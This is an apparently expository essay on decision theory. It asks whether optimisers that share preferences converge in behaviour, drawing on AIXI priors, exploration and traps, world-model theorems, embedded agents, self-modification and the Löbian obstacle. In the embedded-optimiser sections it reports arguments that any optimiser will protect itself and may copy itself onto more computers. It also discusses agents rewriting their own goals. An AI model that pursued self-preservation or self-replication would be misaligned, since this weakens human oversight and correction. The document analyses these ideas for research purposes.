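The value of a course of action is its average future reward, weighted by the discount factors, so it lies between 0 and 1. An agent that departs from the policy gets nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 in any other, so departing has a value of at most 0.0099. Following the policy has the same value under both parts of the prior, because the punishing world copies the ordinary prior's predictions. As long as that value is above 0.01, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

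The agent also never discovers its mistake. While it follows the policy, the punishing world and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can favour one over the other. After a million steps, the punishing world still has 99.01% of the weight.

Suppose one litre of water earns a reward of 1/3 and three litres earn a reward of 1. An AIXI whose dogma is to stay at the slow tap expects a reward of about 0.33 per step there, more than 30 times what it expects from leaving. A second AIXI has the same reward function and the same planning ability, but its dogma is to stay at the fast tap. After 1,000 steps, the first has 1,000 litres and the second has 2,991, and the gap grows by two litres each step after that.

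Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within that margin of what the policy would earn, whatever world it is in. If the agent counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Predicting what an AIXI agent will do therefore requires knowing its prior as well as its rewards.

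### Longer horizons can protect a dogma

A threat of endless punishment deters only an agent that cares about the future. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right and the rest wrong. The policy averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, so a far-sighted AIXI follows it, even though guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

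An AIXI that counts only the next reward will escape the dogma. Leike and Hutter call such an agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Whenever it expects the guess the dogma prescribes to be wrong, it guesses the other way, since that loses it no expected reward. It then earns a reward that the punishing world could not have given, so it rules that world out.

Unlike the first construction, a second one in the same paper works only up to a fixed horizon. For an agent that counts only its first m steps, Leike and Hutter build an *indifference prior*, which in effect scrambles the agent's actions with a random key m steps long. No action then has a predictable effect within those steps, so every policy is equally good and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If the agent's lifetime grows while the prior stays the same, the key no longer covers all its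 actions and the argument fails.

Leike and Hutter also mention a class of worlds in which the prior's bias does wear off. In these worlds, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. An agent whose prior contains only such worlds can't expect endless punishment, because none of them contains it. If its planning horizon also grows without limit as it ages, the value it achieves approaches the best possible.

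A constant discount factor does not meet that last condition. With a factor of 0.95, the next 90 steps hold 99% of the remaining weight, whatever step the agent has reached. If step t instead has a weight of 1/t², the next 940 or so steps hold 99% of the remaining weight at step 10, and about the next 99,000 do at step 1,000. For an agent with these weights, the loss from trying something new stays the same while the period in which it can use what it learns keeps growing.

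### Two objections to the dogmatic prior

Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter say that we should consider it unnatural. But it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes it. One proposal is to accept a programming language only if it is easy to translate between it and some standard language. With ε = 0.01, a program for the standard language needs only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating the other way takes more bits because the translation has to specify the dogma, but a simple dogma can be specified in few bits. The proposal also replaces the choice of prior with the choice of a standard language.

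A defender of the claim might instead say that the AIXI at the slow tap has less optimisation power. Measured in bits, it does, because more outcomes are at least as good as 1,000 litres than are at least as good as 2,991. This defence saves the claim but makes it much less useful. Both agents plan perfectly, so an observer can learn that their powers differ only by finding out how well each does in this particular world, which is what the claim was meant to predict.

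Averaging over many worlds does not give a neutral measure of power either. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence scores a policy by its average value over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and that a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum when the measure uses a suitable prior.

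### When opinions merge

Differences in priors wear off when agents watch the same events, provided neither has ruled out the truth. Suppose a valve opens on either 60% or 40% of attempts. One robot is 99% sure the rate is 60%, and another is 99% sure it is 40%. Each time the valve opens, both robots multiply their odds on 60% by 1.5, and each time it stays shut, they divide them by 1.5.

If the true figure is 60%, then after 100 attempts the valve will typically have opened 20 more times than it stayed shut, and each robot's odds on the true figure will have risen by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The robot that began at 1 to 99 is then 97% sure of the true figure. After 200 attempts, it is typically more than 99.99% sure. The ratio between the two robots' odds never changes, but their probabilities both approach 100%, so they make nearly the same forecasts. A robot that began with a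 probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, because zero times any factor is zero.

This is called the merging of opinions, and it extends to agents that act. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that gives some weight to the true world and follows any fixed policy. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's overall forecast and the forecasts of the worlds it still gives weight to shrinks to zero. These worlds always include the true one, so the agent's forecast approaches the truth, even about the distant future.

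However, merging applies only to forecasts of what will happen if the agent keeps following its policy, and does not extend to actions the agent never takes. The AIXI at the slow tap forecasts that tap's water perfectly, and its false belief about every other tile doesn't affect those forecasts. If an undogmatic robot stood at the same tap, the two would soon agree about how much water they would collect there, but could still disagree completely about what would happen if they walked east.

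Merging therefore supports the claim about optimisers only conditionally. If two optimisers take the same actions and see the same results, they will come to expect the same things from carrying on as before. But this assumes that they take the same actions, which is part of what the claim was supposed to establish.

### Identical sellers, different prices

Two agents with identical priors can still end up with different beliefs, because luck affects what each one sees. For example, two shopkeepers in separate towns might sell the same item to one customer a day. At the low price the customer always buys and the shop makes £1. At the high price a sale makes £2, but the shopkeepers don't know whether customers will buy 70% or 30% of the time, and they think the two equally likely. The high price therefore makes an average of either £1.40 or 60p a day. In both towns the true figure is £1.40.

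Both shopkeepers start with the high price because they may learn something useful for later. A few early refusals make the 30% figure seem more likely, and once the high price no longer seems worth another try, the shopkeeper switches to the low one. Customers always buy at the low price, so their purchases reveal nothing about the high one, and the shopkeeper never has a reason to switch back.

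For a perfect planner, the point at which to give up depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Gives up when refusals exceed sales by | Chance of wrongly giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, two such shopkeepers have a 30% chance of settling on different prices for good, even though they have the same preferences, prior and market, and unlimited planning power. Each does the best thing given what it has seen, and each is right about what will happen at its own price.

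More patient shopkeepers behave more alike because each extra trial is worth more to them. With a discount factor of 0.999, the chance that they end up at different prices is only about 0.5%. That chance stays above zero at any fixed discount factor below 1, but an observer comparing two very patient sellers in a simple market could reasonably ignore it. The dogmatic AIXI is a harder case because its prior makes the first trial look disastrous.

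### What a competent agent must know

Another argument for agreement is based on agents' competence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough goals must have learned an accurate *world model*, an estimate of how likely each next state is given the present state and action. If so, two competent agents in the same world have similar models, regardless of how they were built or what priors they started with.

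The world in the proof has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also offer a choice of sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has a depth of three.

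An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to plan, have consistent preferences or use a model.

An observer can then find out what the agent knows by giving it either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose pressing a lever opens a sticky valve with probability p. The agent is told to either turn left first and then have the valve open at most k times in 50 attempts, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. Its first turn shows which option it has chosen.

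If p is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 openings is 44% and the chance of at most 25 is 56%. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every k up to 24 and left from 25 onwards. The observer divides 25 by 50 to get an estimate of 0.5. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if its chance is at least half the other's, so its switch can come anywhere from 23 to 27. The estimate then lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

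Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, for an agent competent up to a depth n greater than one:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the first turn adds one. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Goal depth | Perfect agent | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.99 |
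|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | no useful limit |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The models recovered from two agents can differ by at most twice these amounts. At a depth of 101, this limit is 0.14 for two perfect agents and 0.20 for two with a failure rate of 0.5. At a depth of 10,001, even agents that achieve only a hundredth of the best possible success rate must have models within 0.14 of each other. In this sense, a longer horizon makes beliefs more alike. The result is the same for a neural network as for a hand-written planner, because the observer uses only behaviour.

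### Competence is an assumption

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is competent at many goals and deduce that it has an accurate model. They don't prove that an agent with one goal will become competent at others. Their proof requires the agent to respond well to n either-or goals for each transition. A robot that wants water and can't take instructions doesn't meet the definition, even if it collects water perfectly. The heap of matter from the first section pursues one goal by chance, so it need not have a model of anything its goal doesn't require.

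The dogmatic AIXI falls outside the theorem for the same reason. Because it won't leave the slow tap, it fails completely at any goal that requires visiting another tile, even though a better agent could easily achieve that goal. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out the endless punishment the agent expects for leaving. The counterexample therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Before applying the theorem to two real systems, someone has to test both on many different goals.

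An accurate model of common events can also leave out rare ones. Suppose the valve opens on only 1% of attempts. A perfect agent would bet on no openings in 50 attempts, which has a 61% chance. It would make the same bet if the valve opened on 0.1% of attempts, when the chance is 95%. Two agents whose estimates of how often the valve opens differ tenfold can therefore both do perfectly on these goals. Goals of moderate depth don't force agents to agree about a rare accident, even though it could matter more than all the common events combined.

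The recovered model describes the real world as reflected in the agent's behaviour, which may differ from what the agent believes. An agent that knows a great deal but plans badly may not be competent enough for the method to work. Richens and colleagues add that the same questions can recover an agent's own beliefs, true or false, under the different assumption that its behaviour is nearly optimal given those beliefs. This version is more useful for checking whether two systems disagree, but it assumes that each has a world model.

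Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. Richens and colleagues consider a *myopic* agent that is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action, and prove that its behaviour doesn't constrain its estimate of any transition probability. Suppose two levers are equally likely to open the valve. An agent that must open it on the next step can pull either lever and still be perfect, whether the true chance is 10% or 90%. Its choice shows at most which action is better. Over several steps, it would have to weigh one uncertain sequence of actions against another, so the actual probabilities would matter.

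### How well the method works in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The agents learned explicit models and planned with them, but the method had access only to their behaviour. The method used a simpler set of either-or goals than the main proof and had weaker guarantees.

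| Largest goal depth used | Average error, 500 steps of experience | Average error, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities from the better-trained agents with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem.

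Deeper questions made little difference beyond a depth of 50, presumably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models. Twenty times as much experience cut the error by about four-fifths. All that experience came from random behaviour, though, and agents that chose their own experience might have avoided the states they disliked and learned much less about them. The experiment is evidence that the method can infer an agent's model from its behaviour, but all the agents had the same design, so it doesn't compare differently built ones.

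*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes three of the assumptions. The original proof covered only agents that never act at random. Cifuentes also covers agents that sometimes do, if their failure rate is below one half, but the limit on the error is looser. For a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, the limit is about 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one with a failure rate of 0.25. The method stops working at a failure rate of one half, because an agent can achieve that by tossing a coin between the two options, and choices made that way contain no information about the world.

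The second change lets the agent see only imperfect signs of the state it is in. The theorem still holds, even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. An agent can therefore wander at random until it happens to have made the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first one, about which option is more likely to succeed, and for that it has to know the hidden probability. Cifuentes notes that an agent may achieve such a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

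This limits what the extension adds for real systems, which people usually judge by visible results and clock time. The third change helps more because it simplifies the test. The original either-or goals each combine a huge number of possible sequences, whereas Cifuentes needs only two per goal, such as one opening of the valve or several failures in a row. If a perfect agent prefers two failures in a row to one opening, but prefers one opening to three failures in a row, then p must lie between 0.32 and 0.38. For agents that don't act at random, the error from such questions falls faster with depth than the error limit in the original theorem.

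### Exploration as a repair

The dogmatic agent keeps its false belief because it never tests that belief. Leike and Hutter trace this to discounting, which makes an agent start collecting rewards while it still knows little and has to rely on its prior. The usual fix is to make the agent explore whether or not it expects exploring to increase its reward.

One agent of this kind, BayesExp, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Suppose it is 99.01% sure that leaving the slow tap means endless punishment, and it considers only one other world possible. Leaving would reveal which world it is in, an expected gain of about 0.08 bits of information. Once the threshold drops below that, the agent leaves. BayesExp's shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero in every computable world, whatever universal prior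 it starts with.

*Thompson sampling* is simpler. The agent draws one world at random, with its current beliefs as the probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. A robot with the dogma about the slow tap would draw the harmless world 0.99% of the time, which gives it an even chance of doing so within 70 draws and a 99% chance within 463. The dogma would be gone the first time the robot left the tap without punishment. If each draw lasted 90 steps, 70 draws would take 6,300 steps, so the difference between two robots could persist for a long time even with this repair.

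Leike and colleagues make each draw last long enough to cover most of the weight the agent gives to the future, and later draws cover a growing share of it. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value then goes to zero in every world the prior includes. The chance of a large gap at any given time therefore also goes to zero, but the agent may still make occasional mistakes for ever.

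Two Thompson samplers with different priors will therefore both end up doing nearly as well as they can. But "the best achievable value" means the best the agent can achieve from its current position, given what it has already done. If the two samplers are in different positions by then, both can be optimal and still have very different outcomes.

### Traps

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room with a tap and the other to a dry room, and the robot can't tell beforehand which is which. Every action in the dry room earns zero reward, so whatever the robot does there is optimal. Two exploring robots with different priors may choose different doors, and each will then behave optimally for ever, even though only one has water.

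No learning method can avoid this in every world. Suppose the tap is behind the left door in one version of the floor and behind the right door in another. Any rule for choosing must pick the dry room with probability at least one half in one of the two versions. Its expected loss there is at least half of all the water it could have had, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that traps rule out any guarantee that an agent's total loss will grow more slowly than time.

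Such a guarantee is possible if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove one for Thompson sampling, under further conditions on how the agent discounts the future. The agent's loss per step, compared with an agent that knew the world from the start, shrinks to zero. So if two such agents start with different priors in a world without traps, the difference in their reward per step also shrinks to zero, though they may still choose different plans that are equally good.

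In a world with traps, exploration can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose value approaches the best achievable in every computable world, with probability 1. They prove that if the true world offers no way to approach the maximum reward permanently, every event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second result incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to damage itself.

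This is because such an agent must keep trying everything. While its rewards stay below the maximum, some computable world always fits all its observations and would reward a course of action it has not tried often enough. To do well in that world too, it has to try that course of action more often. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

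Exploration therefore supports the claim less strongly than the convergence theorems suggest. An agent that destroys itself while exploring still meets the theorems' standard, because no policy could do better from the state it is then in. Cohen and colleagues argue that researchers who assume agents can recover from their mistakes may have learned the wrong lessons about exploring dangerous worlds. The dogmatic agent's caution then looks less foolish, because an agent that has never left the slow tap can't tell whether its fear is justified.

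Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can act on its behalf. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so, and this probability falls towards zero over time. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a simple world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the exploring agents they compared it with.

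The guarantee is limited, because a Mentee whose mentor never leaves the slow tap may never learn that the fast one is safe. Two Mentees with different mentors may therefore keep different beliefs about the fast tap. If two Mentees with the same mentor behave alike, the mentor could be the reason, even if their own preferences, power and world would not have been enough to make them do so.

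## Checking whether the optimiser's own construction matters

An agent that can destroy itself while exploring is part of the world it acts on, which makes it an *embedded optimiser*. This made no difference in most of the earlier examples. The robot could choose the wrong door, but its motors never failed and its computer never overheated. Real hardware needs power, cooling and repair, and the network, the planner and the heap of matter need them in different forms. The best action can therefore differ between them even if they have the same preferences.

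### Two robots and a charger

Suppose two robots want as much water as possible and know where both taps are. One runs on mains power. The other has a battery that lasts nine steps, and recharging it takes five steps at a charger on the starting tile. The mains robot walks to the fast tap and stays there. The battery robot has to be back at the charger by its ninth step, so a trip to the fast tap leaves only two steps for collecting water, which yields six litres. A trip to the slow tap yields eight litres. Over a long horizon, the battery robot should keep going back to the slow tap, where it averages 0.57 litres per step, compared with three for the mains robot.

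With a battery that lasts 20 steps, a trip to the fast tap yields 39 litres and a trip to the slow tap only 19. Both robots then use the fast tap, though one keeps leaving to recharge. A single component can therefore determine whether two optimisers share a strategy. One could call this a difference in optimisation power, as with the dogmatic AIXI, but only after learning about the battery.

An optimiser's speed also affects which opportunities it can use. A door that stays open for one second is an opportunity for a system that makes a thousand decisions per second, but not for one that makes one per minute. Marks notes that an optimiser running on silicon can be sped up, can run in many copies at once and can connect directly to factory machines. Its best first step may be to copy itself onto more computers, which the heap cannot do.

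Marks also argues that any optimiser will protect itself, whatever it prefers, because it can optimise more easily while it exists. If so, all three systems share a strategy but act differently because their weak points differ. The network's owner might worry about a power cut, whereas the heap might fall apart if the room gets too warm.

### How long a chance arrangement lasts

Engineers can give the network and the planner a power supply and spare parts, but nobody has given the heap either, so it is unclear why it would keep working. Physicists have studied a similar question in the debate about *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form through random thermal fluctuations instead of evolving.

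Carroll (2017) explains the physics in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. The *entropy* of a state is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. A system at its highest entropy, such as a gas at an even temperature, sometimes drops to a lower entropy by chance. The probability of a drop of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large drops are extremely rare.

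Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. In the cold, empty space of the far future, making that much matter from stray radiation would require entropy to fall by about 10⁶⁶. Such brains would then form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it makes no practical difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years. A universe that lasted as long as ours has so far would contain practically no such brains, but one that lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds would contain far more of them than ordinary observers.

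The same formula implies that, among fluctuations that meet a given condition, the most common are those that barely meet it. If the condition is that an observer exists, the typical case is a lone brain surrounded by heat. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) predicts that such a brain would soon disintegrate. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) finds that momentary brains should be far more common than lasting ones.

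Describing the heap as arranged "by chance" is therefore incomplete. Almost all chance arrangements that move water towards the tank now will stop working very soon. If the thought experiment requires the heap to work for a million steps, we have to condition on that, and the typical heap that meets the condition will have whatever power supply and repair mechanisms it needs to last that long, with little to spare.

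Nothing makes a chance arrangement match its surroundings, either. In Carroll's example, a camera fluctuates into existence with a picture in its memory, and the scene in the picture almost certainly never happened. *Realism about the external world* (2026) derives this mismatch from entropy. The entropy of a brain and its surroundings together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only when neither contains information about the other. Since most fluctuations are close to the highest entropy that the condition allows, most chance brains contain almost no information about their surroundings.

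If the heap collects water, its structure must match the position of the tap it uses. If that tap runs dry and the next one could be on any of 16 tiles, a heap with a fixed course has a one in 16 chance of heading to the right tile. A heap that can search doesn't need the right course built in.

Physicists disagree about whether Boltzmann brains would occur at all. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space in the far future would settle into a quantum state that does not change, so it would not have the fluctuations needed to produce them. Others dispute their account of what counts as an event in such a state. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) still treats the brains as an obvious obstacle for its type of cosmological model. The claim about optimisers only concerns what the heap would do if it existed, so it does not depend on this dispute.

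### A lucky list or a working planner

A counting argument suggests what a long-lasting heap would be like inside. Suppose the heap's matter already forms a computer that controls a robot, and random bits fill the computer's memory. The robot has four possible moves at each step, so two bits specify one move and 2n bits specify a list of n moves. The chance that random bits match a given list is therefore 1 in 2²ⁿ, or about one in a million for ten moves.

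A working planner might take a million bits. The chance of getting it at random is 1 in 2^1,000,000, but the planner can then produce as many good moves as the robot needs. At 500,000 steps, the list and the planner are equally likely. At 500,010 steps, the planner is about a million times as likely, and each further step multiplies this ratio by four. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a version of the ideal agent AIXI a similar prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length.

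An observer who has seen the robot make 500,010 good moves should therefore be almost certain that its computer contains more than a lucky list. This matters for the next move, because a list that has been lucky so far has only a one in four chance of getting it right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws on work by Hutter and Müller to make a related point about Boltzmann brains, which are observers formed by chance. Observers whose prior favours simple programs will regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions, even if they know that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

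The figure of 500,000 steps depends on there being only one good list. If two of the four moves were equally good at every step, choosing well by luck would take one bit per step instead of two, and the planner would become likelier than a list only after a million steps. The argument also holds only if no program shorter than a planner would work. If repeating the same few moves forever were good enough, a 1,000-bit program could do it, and that program would be likelier than the list after 500 steps and always likelier than the planner. The counting argument is therefore a reason to expect the shortest program that does the job, and that program is a planner only if the job requires planning.

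It also doesn't apply to matter that has to fluctuate out of empty space. On Carroll's figures, forming each proton lowers entropy by about 10⁴² units, while arranging matter to encode a million bits lowers it by only about 700,000. The most likely working heap would therefore be the lightest, almost regardless of how complicated its program was.

### A table with every answer

A list of moves is not an optimiser, because the moves stay the same even if somebody carries the robot away. To recover from disturbances without planning, a system would need a table with the right move for every possible history of observations. The philosopher Ned Block popularised such lookup tables in 1981 with a thought experiment about a machine that holds conversations.

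The table roughly doubles in size with each step. If each observation is a single yes or no, the robot needs one entry for its first move, two for its second and four for its third, or 2ⁿ − 1 entries for n steps. With two bits per entry, a table for 19 steps takes 1,048,574 bits. A million-bit planner is therefore more likely to arise by chance than a table that can deal with disturbances from the 19th step on, rather than only after 500,000 steps. A table for 266 steps would have more than 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe.

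*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that writing a policy as an explicit table only makes sense if the number of possible observations is finite. The table can also cover only a finite number of steps. One that covers 19 steps matches the planner for those steps but has no entry for the twentieth.

In an embedded setting, the table's best moves can differ from the planner's even before the table runs out. A table for 60 steps would fill about 290,000 one-terabyte drives, and a fire in the storage building could destroy it. Its best moves might therefore include protecting that building, which wouldn't help the planner. A table that contains only the planner's moves wouldn't include moves to protect the building.

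The table and the counting argument together give some support to the claim about optimisers. A chance arrangement that keeps recovering from varied disturbances over a long horizon very probably works by a compact rule. But it may not plan the way the other two systems do, and its preferences may differ from theirs in situations that have not yet come up.

### The argument that origins wear off

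Differences in hardware need not last, because an optimiser that is part of the world can change itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent with versatile enough parts, such as arms and fingers, can in principle rewrite its own source code. Given time, the network, the planner and the heap could each rebuild themselves, or make successors, to the best design available. If they all chose the same design, their original construction would affect only the early part of a long horizon.

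The robot with the nine-step battery shows how this might work. Suppose it can spend its first 100 steps laying a cable to the mains, including recharging stops, then walk to the fast tap and stay there. With a horizon of ten steps, it can't finish the cable. With 1,000 steps, it collects 2,691 litres, or 90% of the mains robot's total, and with 10,000 steps it collects 99%. The loss stays at 300 litres as the horizon grows, just as the detour to reach a turnpike doesn't get longer with the journey.

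This is the best argument that construction stops mattering, but it holds only if the optimisers have the means to rebuild themselves and one design is best for all of them. A heap without movable parts may never be able to lay a cable. If two designs are equally good, each optimiser has reason to keep the one it has. Suppose both designs collect three litres per step and switching uses up 300 litres. If an improvement made the other design better by 0.01 litres per step, an optimiser that switched would need 30,000 steps to recover the 300 litres, without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the improvement is worth about one litre in total, so switching is never worthwhile.

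The best design also depends on the task. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define a "Gödel agent" as the most flexible and self-improving agent only relative to a family of agents, a family of environments and a time horizon. Two robots that want the same thing may rebuild themselves differently if one expects drought and the other expects floods, and their beliefs would then continue to shape their construction.

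### Surviving long enough to rebuild

An optimiser must also survive until it has finished rebuilding. If the battery robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step while it lays the cable, its chance of finishing is 37%. If the chance of breaking down is 0.1% per step, its chance of finishing is 90%. A longer horizon does not make up for this difference, because a broken robot collects nothing however much time is left. The typical chance arrangement is even less likely to finish, since it disintegrates almost as soon as it forms.

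An optimiser's chance of finishing depends on its original construction. Those that do finish might look very much alike, so an observer who saw only them could wrongly conclude that origins don't matter. The risk of not finishing can also change what an optimiser should do. A fragile robot might do better to collect eight litres at a time from the slow tap than to start on a cable it probably won't finish.

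An optimiser can last indefinitely only if rebuilding keeps reducing its risk of failure. If the chance of failure between one rebuild and the next stays at 10%, about one optimiser in 200 survives 50 such periods. If the risk starts at 10% and each rebuild halves it, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. Zimmermann and colleagues use ideas from ruin theory, the mathematics of whether a gambler or an insurer eventually goes bankrupt, to define what the best agent is as the horizon grows without limit. They do this by adding negative goals, which are outcomes for the agent to avoid.

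### Keeping the same preferences

Even if two optimisers survive and choose the same design, they will act alike only if they keep the same preferences. Steve Omohundro gave the usual reason to expect that they will. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if its future versions also pursue it, so it should not want to change that goal. Everitt and colleagues find that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees a modification's consequences and judges the future by its current utility function.

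Both parts of the condition are necessary. Suppose the robot with a ten-step horizon finds a button that immediately pours one litre into its tank but also replaces its desire for water with a desire to stand still. Without the button, it can collect 21 litres.

| How the robot judges the future | What it expects if it presses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences it will have then | A perfect result, since standing still is easy | Presses, and ends with one litre |
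| By its current preferences, without foreseeing the change in its behaviour | 22 litres | Presses, and ends with one litre |
| By its current preferences, foreseeing the change | One litre | Leaves the button alone and collects 21 litres |

Many learning systems don't meet the condition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that *model-free* learners, which learn what to do without predicting what will happen, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Learners such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of one policy while following another, don't predict how a modification would change their later policy. A third requirement is that the utility function not reward the modification, which is harder to guarantee if the agent learned that function from data.

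A hand-written planner may be able to copy its utility function into a successor as a file. Many trained networks have no separate goal to copy. They learn directly which actions to take, because learning a good policy during training takes less computation than searching for a plan before every action. To build a different kind of successor, such a network would first have to work out its own preferences, and would face the same difficulties as an outside observer. Training the successor to imitate the network's behaviour might not be enough, because a more powerful successor would probably meet many situations that never came up in training.

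The network could preserve its preferences by running exact copies of itself on more or faster computers, but the copies would also keep its original construction. Adopting a new design would remove that construction but put the preferences at risk. This trade-off is a serious problem for the argument, though less so for an optimiser that stores its goal separately.

Some critics of the idea that goals survive unchanged think systems will have to give up part of their original goals as they become more capable. Others expect the goals to shift only slightly each time. Even slight shifts could matter. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that an agent that sometimes makes suboptimal decisions can drift exponentially from its original goal as it modifies itself, but that inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't have this effect.

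If an error in preferences started at 1% and grew by a tenth with each rebuild, for example, it would be about 11% after 25 rebuilds and more than 100% after 50. Two optimisers that began with identical preferences could then drift in different directions, and a longer horizon would give them time for more rebuilds. Imperfect optimisers have the most to gain from rebuilding, since a perfect planner can improve its hardware but not its choices, and they are also the most likely to lose their goals in the process. Optimisers with self-regarding preferences may not want to build successors at all if they don't count the successors' achievements as their own.

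### Proving that a successor is safe

A cautious planner might refuse to build a successor until it has proved that the successor will serve its goal. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct design for such agents fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

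Suppose the planner acts only on what it can prove, and its successor will use the same rules of proof. To trust the successor in general, the planner has to prove that any statement the successor can prove is true. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. With □φ standing for "φ is provable", the derivation is as follows:

1. Assume that the system proves □φ → φ.
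2. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Systems strong enough for arithmetic contain such sentences.
3. If ψ is provable, then □ψ → φ is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
4. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is also provable, because the system can check its own proofs.
5. By steps 3 and 4, if ψ is provable, then so is φ. In symbols, □ψ → □φ.
6. Combining this with the assumption gives □ψ → φ.
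7. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
8. Steps 6 and 7 together prove φ.

The statement φ could be anything, including 0 = 1. A planner that proved that all its successor's future proofs were reliable could therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make its own reasoning worthless. The planner can still trust a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation might be able to prove less than the one before.

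*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from the original work in which an infinite sequence of agents can each justify activating the next, without their power of proof ever falling below a set level. The paper itself suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But that restriction would make part of the machine's original construction permanent, so it doesn't support the argument that an optimiser's original construction matters less over time.

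*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the same problem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of such proofs. An agent that proves something about its surroundings has to start from assumed probabilities, so its conclusions are no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

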